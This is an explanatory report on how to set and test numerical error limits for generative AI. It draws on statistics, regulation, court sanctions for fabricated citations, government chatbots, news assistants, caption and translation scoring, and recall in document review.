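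Testing for consistency can also reveal differences between tools that score similarly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be right. Part of the gap came from refusals, which they counted as failures. Images caused most of the difficulty. The nine best models got 83% to 97% of the text-only families entirely right, but only 64% to 89% of those with images. A tool that reads typed notes may therefore be much more dependable than one that also reads scanned letters, and the hospital should test each kind of input separately.

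Perfect consistency would be a harsh standard for a person too. People who tried one question from each family, once and without a calculator, got 90.8% right, less than the best models scored on one try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to repeat the exercise, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The hospital can respond differently to each kind of error. If a record always produces a faulty draft, running it again will not help, and the developer has to find the cause. If only some runs produce a faulty draft, the hospital can have the tool write two drafts and show the clinician where they differ.

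Running the same records repeatedly is no substitute for testing more patients. Suppose the hospital runs 30 old records ten times each and finds no errors in the 300 drafts. With only 30 patients, that result is compatible with a tool that fails on nearly one record in ten. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% for 300 independent drafts, but these drafts are not independent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a statistical report for NIST, separate accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. The hospital needs the second measure, with its wider interval, because it wants to know how the tool will perform on next month's patients.

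Rewording is a separate check, because success on one version of a question is weak evidence of success on another. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had exactly one failing variant. For the drafting tool, testers could take a record and change the order of the notes, replace "warfarin" with a brand name, or use another ward's abbreviations. The correct summary stays the same, so any new major error is the tool's fault. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise urged NIST to look beyond accuracy to the reliability of AI agents.

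### Groups of patients

A tool can meet its limit overall and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose 500 of a month's 10,000 drafts are for patients who spoke through an interpreter, and 8% of those drafts contain a major error, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The overall rate is about 1.4%, well inside the limit, but these patients are about seven times as likely as other patients to get a draft with a major error.

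A random sample of 1,300 drafts would include only about 65 for such patients. Even if none were faulty, the rate for the group could be as high as 4.5%. To show that a group meets the 2.5% limit, the hospital needs at least 119 drafts from that group with none faulty, so it has to sample extra ones. It then has to weight each group by its real share of drafts when it calculates the overall rate, or the extra drafts will distort the result. The hospital can't do this for every group, but it could choose two or three where it has reason to expect more errors, such as patients with very long stays, and write them into the plan.

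### How a passing result can mislead

When an average is reported without a bound, readers can't tell how large the test was. A vendor who finds one faulty draft in 50 can advertise 98% accuracy, although the tool's true error rate could be as high as 9%.

A tool that exceeds its error limit can still pass a test if the sample is easy. Suppose 70% of the hospital's patients have short, planned stays and the tool makes major errors in 0.5% of their drafts, while for the other 30% it makes them in 8%. The overall rate is 2.75%, above the limit. A vendor who tests only on short, planned stays will report 0.5%, even if every draft is graded fairly. The usual way to prevent this is to have the hospital draw the sample instead of the vendor.

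Leaked questions have the same effect but are harder to notice. If a model's training data included the test's questions and answers, its score partly measures memory. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data that can't have been in their training, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The hospital can protect itself more cheaply by testing on patients discharged after the vendor froze the product.

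Of these faults, choosing the limit after seeing the results is the hardest for outsiders to detect. *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (Shrestha, 2025), by a partner at Innolitics, analysed public summaries of 784 AI devices that had come through FDA review, mostly conventional imaging software. The typical pass mark for sensitivity was 80%, and devices typically beat their own pass mark by about 11 percentage points. Makers may have planned for this margin, since a device has to beat its pass mark by some distance to pass a test of reasonable size. But we would expect the same pattern if they had looked at their results and set the pass mark a little lower.

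The guide advises makers to start with a reasonable guess for the pass mark and refine it as they gather evidence. This is sound if the evidence comes from published studies or earlier devices. If it comes from the test itself, makers can move the pass mark to fit their results, and the test can no longer rule out any system.

Retesting has a similar effect even when the limit does not change. A tool with a true error rate of 2.5% has only a 5% chance of producing 119 drafts without a major error. If the vendor may try up to ten times, with a fresh sample each time, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The vendor could then report that run accurately while leaving out the failed ones. The plan therefore requires a report of every attempt, and the hospital should allow a retest only after the vendor has changed something.

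## Limits in courts, government services and public information

Outside medicine, few uses of generative AI have a numerical test standard. Lawyers, officials and news readers depend on general laws that require accuracy without giving a number, and on how much error each institution tolerates.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as helping officials examine asylum claims, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, or helping judges research the law.

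Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The hospital's rule for its drafting tool, that the 95% upper bound on major errors must be below 2.5% of drafts, is one such threshold. The Act sets no figure, so a provider could choose 10% instead, though a regulator could object that 10% doesn't suit the system's purpose.

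European standards might supply more detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. If the others resemble ISO 14971, the medical risk standard, they will describe how to measure accuracy and let the provider set the acceptable level.

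The missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in May 2026. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly bought time. But a provider that finds the demands heavy may still want a numerical error limit, so that it knows when it has done enough.

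Many systems that make consequential errors are not classed as high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers legal research tools for judges but not for lawyers. It also leaves out search engines that write answers about the news, and probably the hospital's drafting tool.

### Accuracy in data protection law

European and British data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. In 2024, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied this rule to generative AI, reasoning that a model's purpose determines how accurate its outputs must be. A model that summarises customers' complaints must be accurate, for example, but one that helps game designers invent storylines need not be. The ICO also expects developers to tell users how accurate a model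 is and to prevent uses for which it isn't accurate enough.

The ICO's general guidance on AI distinguishes the legal duty to keep personal data accurate from statistical accuracy, meaning how often a system is right. A system doesn't have to be right every time to comply. But if it gets something wrong about a person, that person can ask for a correction, however rarely the system makes mistakes. They don't have to prove negligence or financial loss, which Mark Walters would have had to do in his Georgia defamation case.

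Errors in a chatbot's answers can be hard to get corrected. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking other information about him as well. The Austrian data protection authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

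That month, noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his children, and had included true details such as his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. By the end of 2025, neither complaint had produced a ruling on accuracy. The law gives individuals a strong right in principle, but nobody has yet used it to establish how often a chatbot may be wrong about people.

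### Fabricated citations

Courts have gone furthest towards an error limit of zero, but only for citations of cases that don't exist. A lawyer who cites such a case has breached a duty to the court, however many of the other citations are real.

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) sets out the English position. A barrister acting for a man who needed housing had cited *El Gendi v Camden*, a case that doesn't exist, and the reference number she gave belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they would check a trainee's work. It added that giving a court false citations is likely to breach professional rules, and that a public rebuke alone will rarely be a sufficient response.

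In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals reasoned that a lawyer's signature certifies that existing law supports the document, so signing a brief that rests on invented law is a false certification. The court charged $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation or legal rule. The lawyer had to pay $2,000 for two citations and one rule. The penalty depends on the number of errors regardless of the error rate, so two invented cases among 100 citations cost as much as two among four.

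NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a family dispute over a winery in which a federal judge in Oregon applied the same penalties. The plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented citations and eight invented quotations, and the penalties came to $15,500. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that their lawyers had to pay more than $94,000 of the other side's legal fees. The library also describes a case in which a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months.

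Courts also penalize single errors. In May 2026, a federal judge in California held that even one submission of fabricated citations warrants a sanction, and set it at $1,001, according to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026). In November, So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026) reported that the European Court of Human Rights had barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants. Her submission cited nonexistent cases, and real ones that contradicted her argument. The court noted that a quick check of its database would have revealed many of the errors.

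How a lawyer responds to a citation error affects the penalty more than the number of correct citations does. NWSidebar describes an Oregon firm that included two fake citations in a brief. The firm promptly admitted this and took its own steps to remedy it, which satisfied the court. The High Court likewise considers whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation.

### How common fabricated citations are

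The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits the fall largely to better AI tools. Reporting delays may explain some of it, because he relies partly on people sending him cases and the most recent ones have had the least time to reach him. But the drop of about 19% between the first and third quarters is probably too large to be due to delays alone.

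Charlotin thinks that, all things considered, not that many court cases contain AI-induced errors, and the available figures support him. UIC Law Library counted 367 such cases in US federal courts in 2025. Those courts receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, so judges dealt with these errors in about one case in 800. The true share is higher because courts don't notice every false citation, but an error limit of 1% of cases would leave nearly all of this misconduct unpunished.

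The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of UK cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations, which reached 100 entries in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). By his provisional count, people representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee warns that the list includes suspected and disputed cases and can't be used to tell which group makes more mistakes. People without a lawyer have no professional training and may not know where to look up a case. The Oregon Court of Appeals has nevertheless sanctioned one of them for relying on AI and online search engines.

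### Error rates of legal research tools

Courts regulate what lawyers file, not the tools they use to prepare it, so a lawyer may use software that is wrong one time in three as long as nothing false reaches the judge. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers, and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Some providers had advertised their citations as hallucination-free.

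Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it, so most of the hallucinations they found were not invented cases. They also included questions with a false premise to see whether the tools would accept it, which makes their test harder than ordinary work. Even so, if a lawyer relies on ten unchecked answers for a brief and each independently has a 17% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%.

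The tools have improved since, although the evidence is patchy. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that legal and general AI systems matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on legal research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test used 200 questions and covered ChatGPT and three specialist products. It did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, so it doesn't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that such evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks, and cover only particular tools at a particular time. Litigators have established ways to measure errors in document review, the sorting of evidence before trial, but there are none for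 research tools.

A lawyer using one of these tools could be more accurate than a typical colleague and still face a sanction. Lawyers who do poor research usually miss a relevant case or misread a real one, and courts treat that as ordinary weak argument. An invented case is different because the other side and the judge waste time looking for it. The Oregon court gave this as one of its reasons, and also worried that false precedents undermine a system in which courts decide like cases alike.

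Zero is a workable limit for invented cases because a case either exists or doesn't, and anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two. Checking 30 citations might take an hour. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* also requires filers to verify that quotations appear in the cited case and that any paraphrase is "objectively reasonable". Assessing a paraphrase takes judgment, and lawyers often disagree about what a case stands for. If AI errors shift from inventing cases to overstating real ones, courts will find a limit of zero much harder to apply.

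### Asylum interviews

In April 2025, the UK Home Office published an evaluation of two AI tools it had piloted with asylum caseworkers. One summarised the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other searched the department's policy information about applicants' home countries. The summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. About 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot. Fewer than half of the users who tested the summaries said the tool gave them the correct information.

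The 9% figure combines summaries that lacked references with summaries that were inaccurate. A summary without references may be correct, but the caseworker can't easily check it. An inaccurate summary could lead an official to disbelieve a truthful applicant, for instance if it gives the wrong date for an arrest and so seems to contradict the applicant's written statement. The combined figure doesn't show how many applicants were at risk of a wrong decision.

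In the pilot, somebody also found and removed the flawed summaries, a safeguard that everyday use might lack. Suppose caseworkers used the tool for 10,000 interviews without that safeguard and noticed the problem in 60% of the flawed summaries. They would then decide 360 cases without noticing that the summary was flawed. They could find more of the flawed summaries by reading each transcript in full, but that would use up the 23 minutes the tool is meant to save.

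An EU country that used such a tool would have to decide whether the tool was high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, but Article 6 exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision. A government could argue that a summary is preparatory, but the argument is weak if the caseworker reads the summary instead of the transcript, because anything the summary leaves out can't influence the decision.

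### Government chatbots

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the text of the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, reported in January 2024 on a pilot with about 1,000 users. Nearly 70% found the answers useful, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. It found a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

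The team gave no figure for the accuracy it wanted, but it acted as though it had a limit on errors. It kept the tool off the open website, worked on it further and began a second trial in November 2024 with up to 15,000 business users. The government later announced plans to add the chatbot to its GOV.UK app. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the answers became accurate enough or the government became more willing to accept mistakes.

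New York City's MyCity chatbot, which went public in October 2023, advised business owners on city rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The city left the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. In early 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down.

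A warning to check every answer is of little use to a shop owner who asked the chatbot because the rules were hard to find. It also shifts the cost of errors to the owner, who may be fined for following bad advice, and to the staff, who may lose their tips. A fair test would compare the chatbot with what owners might otherwise do, such as phoning a helpline, searching the city's website or guessing. Neither government published such a comparison.

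### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the largest test of AI assistants on news in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attribution. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

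Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, mostly because of its sourcing. The 20% figure matters more than the 45% to a reader who only wants to know what happened. A publisher also cares about sourcing, because a false claim attributed to the BBC damages the BBC. The graders worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants reuse, so they had a reason to be strict about attribution and were well placed to notice when an assistant misquoted their reports.

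A 2026 test by The New York Times and the AI company Oumi put 4,326 short factual questions to Google's AI Overviews. The answers were right about 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved the feature to a newer model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, which made correct answers harder for readers to confirm. Google objected that the questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches.

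The two tests are hard to compare because facts about the past stay the same while the news changes daily. But an error rate of 9% or 20% would be unacceptable in most medical uses that regulators review, and no regulator checks news answers before the public sees them. The Munich judgment against Google shows that a company can be liable for a particular false answer, but it doesn't limit how many false answers a company may produce.

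### Why tolerance differs

Tolerance in these fields doesn't follow the seriousness of the harm. An asylum applicant can lose far more than the opponent of a careless lawyer. These three features explain more:

| Use | Who bears an error that gets through | Whether it can be undone | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The client, the other side and the court | Usually, if someone finds it before judgment | Opposing lawyers and the judge |
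| Asylum summary | The applicant | On appeal, but perhaps not after removal from the country | A caseworker who is short of time |
| Government chatbot | Whoever follows the advice | Sometimes, though a missed deadline or fine may stand | Usually nobody |
| News answer | The reader and anyone it describes | Rarely, because readers seldom learn of the error | Usually nobody |

In court, opposing lawyers gain by exposing false citations, and judges, who lose time to them, can punish those who file them. News readers have no such incentive to check and often can't tell that anything is wrong, so errors lead to few complaints and little pressure to set a limit. An applicant whose interview the tool has summarised badly has good reason to object, but can't do so without seeing the summary.

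Governments could make errors easier to catch at little cost. Before deciding an asylum case, an official could send the applicant the AI summary and allow time for corrections, so that the person who knows the facts and has the most to lose also checks them. A government chatbot could link to the exact rule behind each answer and record how often users follow the link.

The error limit should also depend on how much people lose when the system doesn't answer. Google can leave out a doubtful AI Overview and still show its ordinary search results, and GOV.UK can send people to the relevant page, so strict limits would do their users little harm. More errors may be acceptable for people who would otherwise get no help, such as someone seeking medical advice at night or a tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer. But a tenant who cites an invented case in court may lose their home, so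 a legal chatbot for the public should at least check automatically that every case it cites exists.

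## Limits in captioning, translation and document review

Broadcasters, translation buyers and litigators have used numerical limits on language errors for years. Generative systems can now caption, translate and sort documents, so these limits are the closest precedent for error limits on generated text.

### Live captions

People who are deaf or hard of hearing rely on captions to follow what speakers say. In 2012, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, began requiring captions on live English-language programmes to match 95% of the spoken words. The test counted every word that differed, so a captioner who wrote "the fire began today" for "the blaze started today" was marked wrong on half the words. In 2014, broadcasters reported that none of them met the requirement. The method proved "ineffective and unworkable", according to the *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024)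 by CAD-ASC, Canada's association of the deaf.

According to CRTC (2019), evaluators now use the NER score instead, which a team at the University of Roehampton in Britain created:

NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deducted for editing errors, in which a captioner's paraphrase loses meaning. R is the total for recognition errors, in which the captioner or the software delivers a wrong or garbled word. A minor error costs 0.25, a standard error 0.5 and a serious error 1. Canada's version sorts differences between the speech and the captions into six types:

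| Difference | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase that keeps the full meaning | 0 |
| Wrong word that the viewer can easily work out | 0.25 |
| Lost detail | 0.25 |
| Wrong word that the viewer can't work out | 0.5 |
| Lost main idea | 0.5 |
| False statement that the viewer can't recognise as false | 1 |

Captions on live English-language programmes have had to score at least 98 for accuracy since 1 March 2020. CRTC (2026), a policy on streaming services, confirms that this minimum still applies to traditional television. Streaming services will have to caption their own live programmes, but the regulator has set no accuracy rate for them "at this time" because it had too little information to justify one.

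If 1,000 words of captions contain 10 minor, 12 standard and 5 serious errors, the deductions are 2.5, 6 and 5, or 13.5 in total, so the captions score 98.65 and pass. At 150 spoken words a minute, the segment lasts less than seven minutes, so viewers would read a false statement about every 80 seconds and have no way to tell that it was false.

SOVO Technologies, a captioning company, told the CRTC that the scoring was too lenient and asked for a limit of 99, which this segment would fail. The regulator kept 98 because it was the international norm and SOVO had given no compelling reason to change it. A limit of 99 would also fail a segment with 60 trivial slips and no false statements, which most viewers would probably prefer to this one. It would be better to keep 98 and add a separate limit on false statements. Without one, 1,000 words with 20 false statements and no other errors would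 score 98 and pass.

The weights also affect what a captioner should do with a half-heard sentence. The deduction is 0.5 for leaving it out and 1 for getting it wrong, so guessing improves the expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. That may be reasonable for a talk show, but it is reckless for an evacuation notice. The Canadian guidelines don't let evaluators make this distinction, because evaluators can't know what matters to each viewer, so a wrong street name in an evacuation notice gets the same deduction as a wrong goalscorer.

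The score accounts for whether viewers can detect an error. For example, the deduction for a wrong name is 0.25 instead of 1 if an on-screen graphic corrects it. Participants in the MHRA's workshop on hallucinations found that medical risk frameworks did not consider detectability.

The limit is the same whether a person or a machine writes the captions. Independent stations, some of which used automatic captioning to save money, asked for a four-year period with a limit of 97 because the software might not reach 98. The CRTC refused, partly because the stations' viewers would have had worse captions.

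### Translation scores

Many translation buyers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scoring framework that dates from 2014 and applies to both human and machine translation. A linguist marks each error in a sample by type, such as an omission or a mistranslation, and by severity. By default, a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. A critical error is one that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

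raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty points ÷ words

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of pass marks. A buyer of legal translation might require 99.5, which allows five penalty points per 1,000 words, or one major error. A buyer of technical help that users write for one another might accept 97.2, which allows 28 points. At 97.2, a 1,000-word text could pass with one critical error and three minor ones. Many buyers therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its score.

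Buyers can also rescale scores so that every kind of text has the same pass mark, such as 85. This makes results easier to read but hides the fact that an 85 for the help text allows more than five times as many penalty points as an 85 for the contract.

The European Parliament, which buys translations from contractors, sets out its own scale in *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024). The table gives each scheme's weights as multiples of its weight for a minor error.

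| Scheme | Minor | Major or standard | Critical or serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER captions | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 |

Captioners have to keep up with speech, while translators have time to find and fix a dangerous mistake, which may partly justify the difference in weights. The translation weights are the better model for a discharge summary, because a clinician can correct it before signing.

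Even a heavily weighted error lowers the score less in a long text. On the Parliament's scale, if all error types have a weight of one, a critical error in a 1,500-character sample reduces the mark from 100 to zero. In a 15,000-character sample, it reduces the mark only to 90, the same as one major error would in the short sample. A large translation buyer told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, and wanted to fail a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose a scoring curve that allows fewer errors per page as the sample gets longer.

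Translations with high average scores can also contain critical errors. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three language models on the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. On one of his works, 29 of 30 translations passed on their scores alone. On another, two passages averaged 86.7 and 89.5, yet all three models made critical errors in both. A reader who knows no Greek could not have found those errors, and a second model's translation would not have been safe either.

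### Human review of machine translation

US health regulations require human review of some machine translations but set no accuracy score for them. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A court has struck down gender identity provisions of the same 2024 rule, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). The translation requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026.

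The health rule does have two advantages over a score. It depends on how important the text is, which the Canadian caption guidelines don't take into account, and it covers every critical document, so a grave error can't be averaged out over a long sample. The hospital could combine the two approaches by having the translator record each critical error they correct. That would show how often the machine's drafts contain critical errors, except for those the translator missed.

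### Recall in litigation

In US lawsuits, each side usually has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, which may be scattered among millions of emails. Lawyers use software to rank or sort the emails, and measure the result by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Recall is the same as sensitivity in a medical test.

Courts have set no fixed minimum for recall, the share of relevant documents that a review finds, but parties often aim for 70% to 80%. In 2012, a Virginia court let the defendants in a dispute over collapsed aircraft hangars use software to find relevant documents after they proposed 75% recall as acceptable. Under a 2018 order in a chicken price-fixing case, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but is not the only sign of one.

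These targets look low next to those for medical tests. One reason is that US procedure requires a reasonable search in proportion to the case, not a perfect one. Another is that the older methods were often worse than lawyers believed. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers who had searched about 40,000 documents for a case about a train accident thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found about 20%.

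To estimate recall, lawyers have to look at what the software rejected. Suppose the software sets aside 900,000 of a million documents, and lawyers find 7,500 relevant ones among the rest. They read a random 1,500 of the rejected documents and find four relevant ones. That suggests the software missed about 2,400 relevant documents, for a recall of 76%. But four is a small number, and the upper confidence bound is about 5,500 missed documents, so the true recall could be as low as 58%.

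The calculation works the same way if a generative model reads each document and decides whether it is relevant, because the model's answer is still yes or no. The calculation treats all documents as equally important, so a side could reach 80% recall and still miss the one email that proves its opponent's case.

### Recall in systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. Reviewers may have to screen thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant studies. Researchers who test screening software often measure how much reading it saves while still finding 95% of the relevant studies.

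Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, 40 of them relevant, and software ranks them by likely relevance. If reviewers find 38 of the 40 by reading the top 1,500, recall is 95% and they have skipped 70% of the abstracts. The usual measure of work saved subtracts five percentage points, giving 65%, because reading a random 95% of the abstracts would also find about 95% of the relevant studies. A tool that marked every abstract as relevant would score poorly because it would save no work.

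The 95% figure began as a convenient point for comparing tools, and researchers did not derive it from the harm a missed study does. It is still close to what people achieve. In a 2020 randomised trial by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues, single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. Software with 95% recall would therefore do better than one screener but slightly worse than a pair.

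Reviewers seem willing to accept less than full recall. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest or experience in the field. The recall they expected from screening with AI ranged from 85% to 92.5%, depending on the conditions. Respondents supported using AI as long as its errors did not change a review's findings. Some were confused about what recall and precision meant, so the figures are only a rough guide.

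It makes more sense to tolerate errors that don't change a review's findings than to require any fixed recall. Missing two small studies out of 40 may change nothing, while missing the largest trial could reverse the conclusion. This standard is harder to test, though, because reviewers can't know which kind of study they have missed until they find it.

### Guidance on generative tools

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, and three similar organisations have adopted a joint position on AI based on the RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). According to Cochrane, reviewers must report their use of AI, take responsibility for it and ensure that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. Under the position, reviewers decide what error rate is acceptable. In a RAISE checklist that Flemyng has presented, they check whether a tool's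 performance meets "your acceptable threshold".

In their 2026 slides *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the right level of performance. They ask reviewers to decide whether to use a tool, use it with extra safeguards or not use it, based on the strength of the evidence, the likely effect of errors and the amount of human oversight.

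They also treat different uses of AI differently. Reviewers should test the tool within their own review if they use it to screen studies, extract data or assess study quality. If they use it to draft text or frame the question, they should check each output. Reviewers can calculate recall for screening, even if the tool is a language model, because screening has a set of correct answers. Drafted text has no such set, so the guidance relies on human checking, as do the rules on clinical decision support.

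Many reviews include too few relevant studies to show that recall is above 95%, which requires at least 59 with none missed. Reviewers therefore have to pool results across reviews. Cochrane's CESAR project may help. Its protocol, published by Gartlehner and colleagues in April 2026, describes a study that will test automated methods inside real reviews.

### What the numbers depend on

Evaluators in all three fields have something to check the output against. Before scoring captions, an evaluator transcribes ten minutes of the programme word for word, leaving out speech that a hearing viewer couldn't make out. Translation evaluators have the source text, and in document review, experts can read a sample of the rejected documents. The hospital has the patient's record, but the record may contradict itself, and nobody can settle the contradiction by listening to a recording.

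Evaluators also need training. In the Canadian trial, those with three hours of training gave inconsistent scores. They became more consistent after the developer of the NER model trained and certified them, and the CRTC now requires certified evaluators. The CRTC still lets broadcasters choose which two programmes to score each month, although one captioning company warned that they would pick their best.

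Even trained raters disagree about short passages. Lommel and colleagues write that, on a single segment, "two linguists are bound to have three opinions", and they attribute this to the ambiguity of language, not to poor training. For a stable result, they recommend a sample of more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, treats samples of under 250 words as too small to score.

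However, grave errors count for less in larger samples. If a discharge summary has 400 words, the hospital would have to pool about nine to reach 3,400 words. One critical error in the batch would add 25 penalty points and lower the score to about 99.3, which is below the pass mark for legal text but well above the one for technical help. The caption score would be far more lenient. Leaving out a blood thinner would add at most 0.5 penalty points as a lost main idea, so the tool could omit it from every summary and score about 99.9 each time. The hospital could use a pooled score to track general quality, but it would still need its limit on the share of drafts with a major error.

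The tasks are also narrow. A caption evaluator only has to judge whether each sentence kept its meaning, while someone grading a discharge summary also has to decide which parts of the record belonged in it. The hospital could narrow that task by listing eight facts that every summary must contain, such as the diagnosis, the new medicines and the follow-up date, and measuring recall on those. At 99% recall, a month's drafts would omit 800 of the 80,000 required facts. If each omission were in a different draft, 8% of patients would have an incomplete summary. To be sure that no more than 2.5% of drafts omitted a required fact, the hospital would need a recall of at least 99.7%.

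## Keeping a system within its limit after release

Suppose the hospital's drafting tool has passed its test, with an upper confidence bound below 2.5% on the share of drafts containing a major error. That result covers one version of the tool, used on the patients and records from the weeks the hospital sampled.

### Why a passed test expires

A change in the mix of patients can raise a system's error rate even if the software stays the same. The tool described earlier makes major errors in 0.5% of drafts for short, planned stays and 8% for all other stays. If the other stays are 15% of the total, the overall rate is about 1.6%. If the hospital then takes on a neighbour's emergency admissions and the share of other stays rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 2.75%, which is over the limit.

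A system's error rate can also rise when records or equipment change. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, told the FDA's advisers in November 2024 that monitoring typically reveals when a site's new scanner settings have made an AI tool less accurate. According to FDA minutes, he said clinicians then restore the old settings or stop using the tool for that purpose. A new template for nursing notes could similarly make the drafting tool less accurate.

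A tool that was accepted by comparison with existing practice may need to be reassessed when that practice improves. Early in the pandemic, an AI tool that looked for Covid-19 in chest X-rays influenced 20% of clinical decisions at UC San Diego Health. The hospital group stopped using it in 2020 because ordinary Covid testing had improved.

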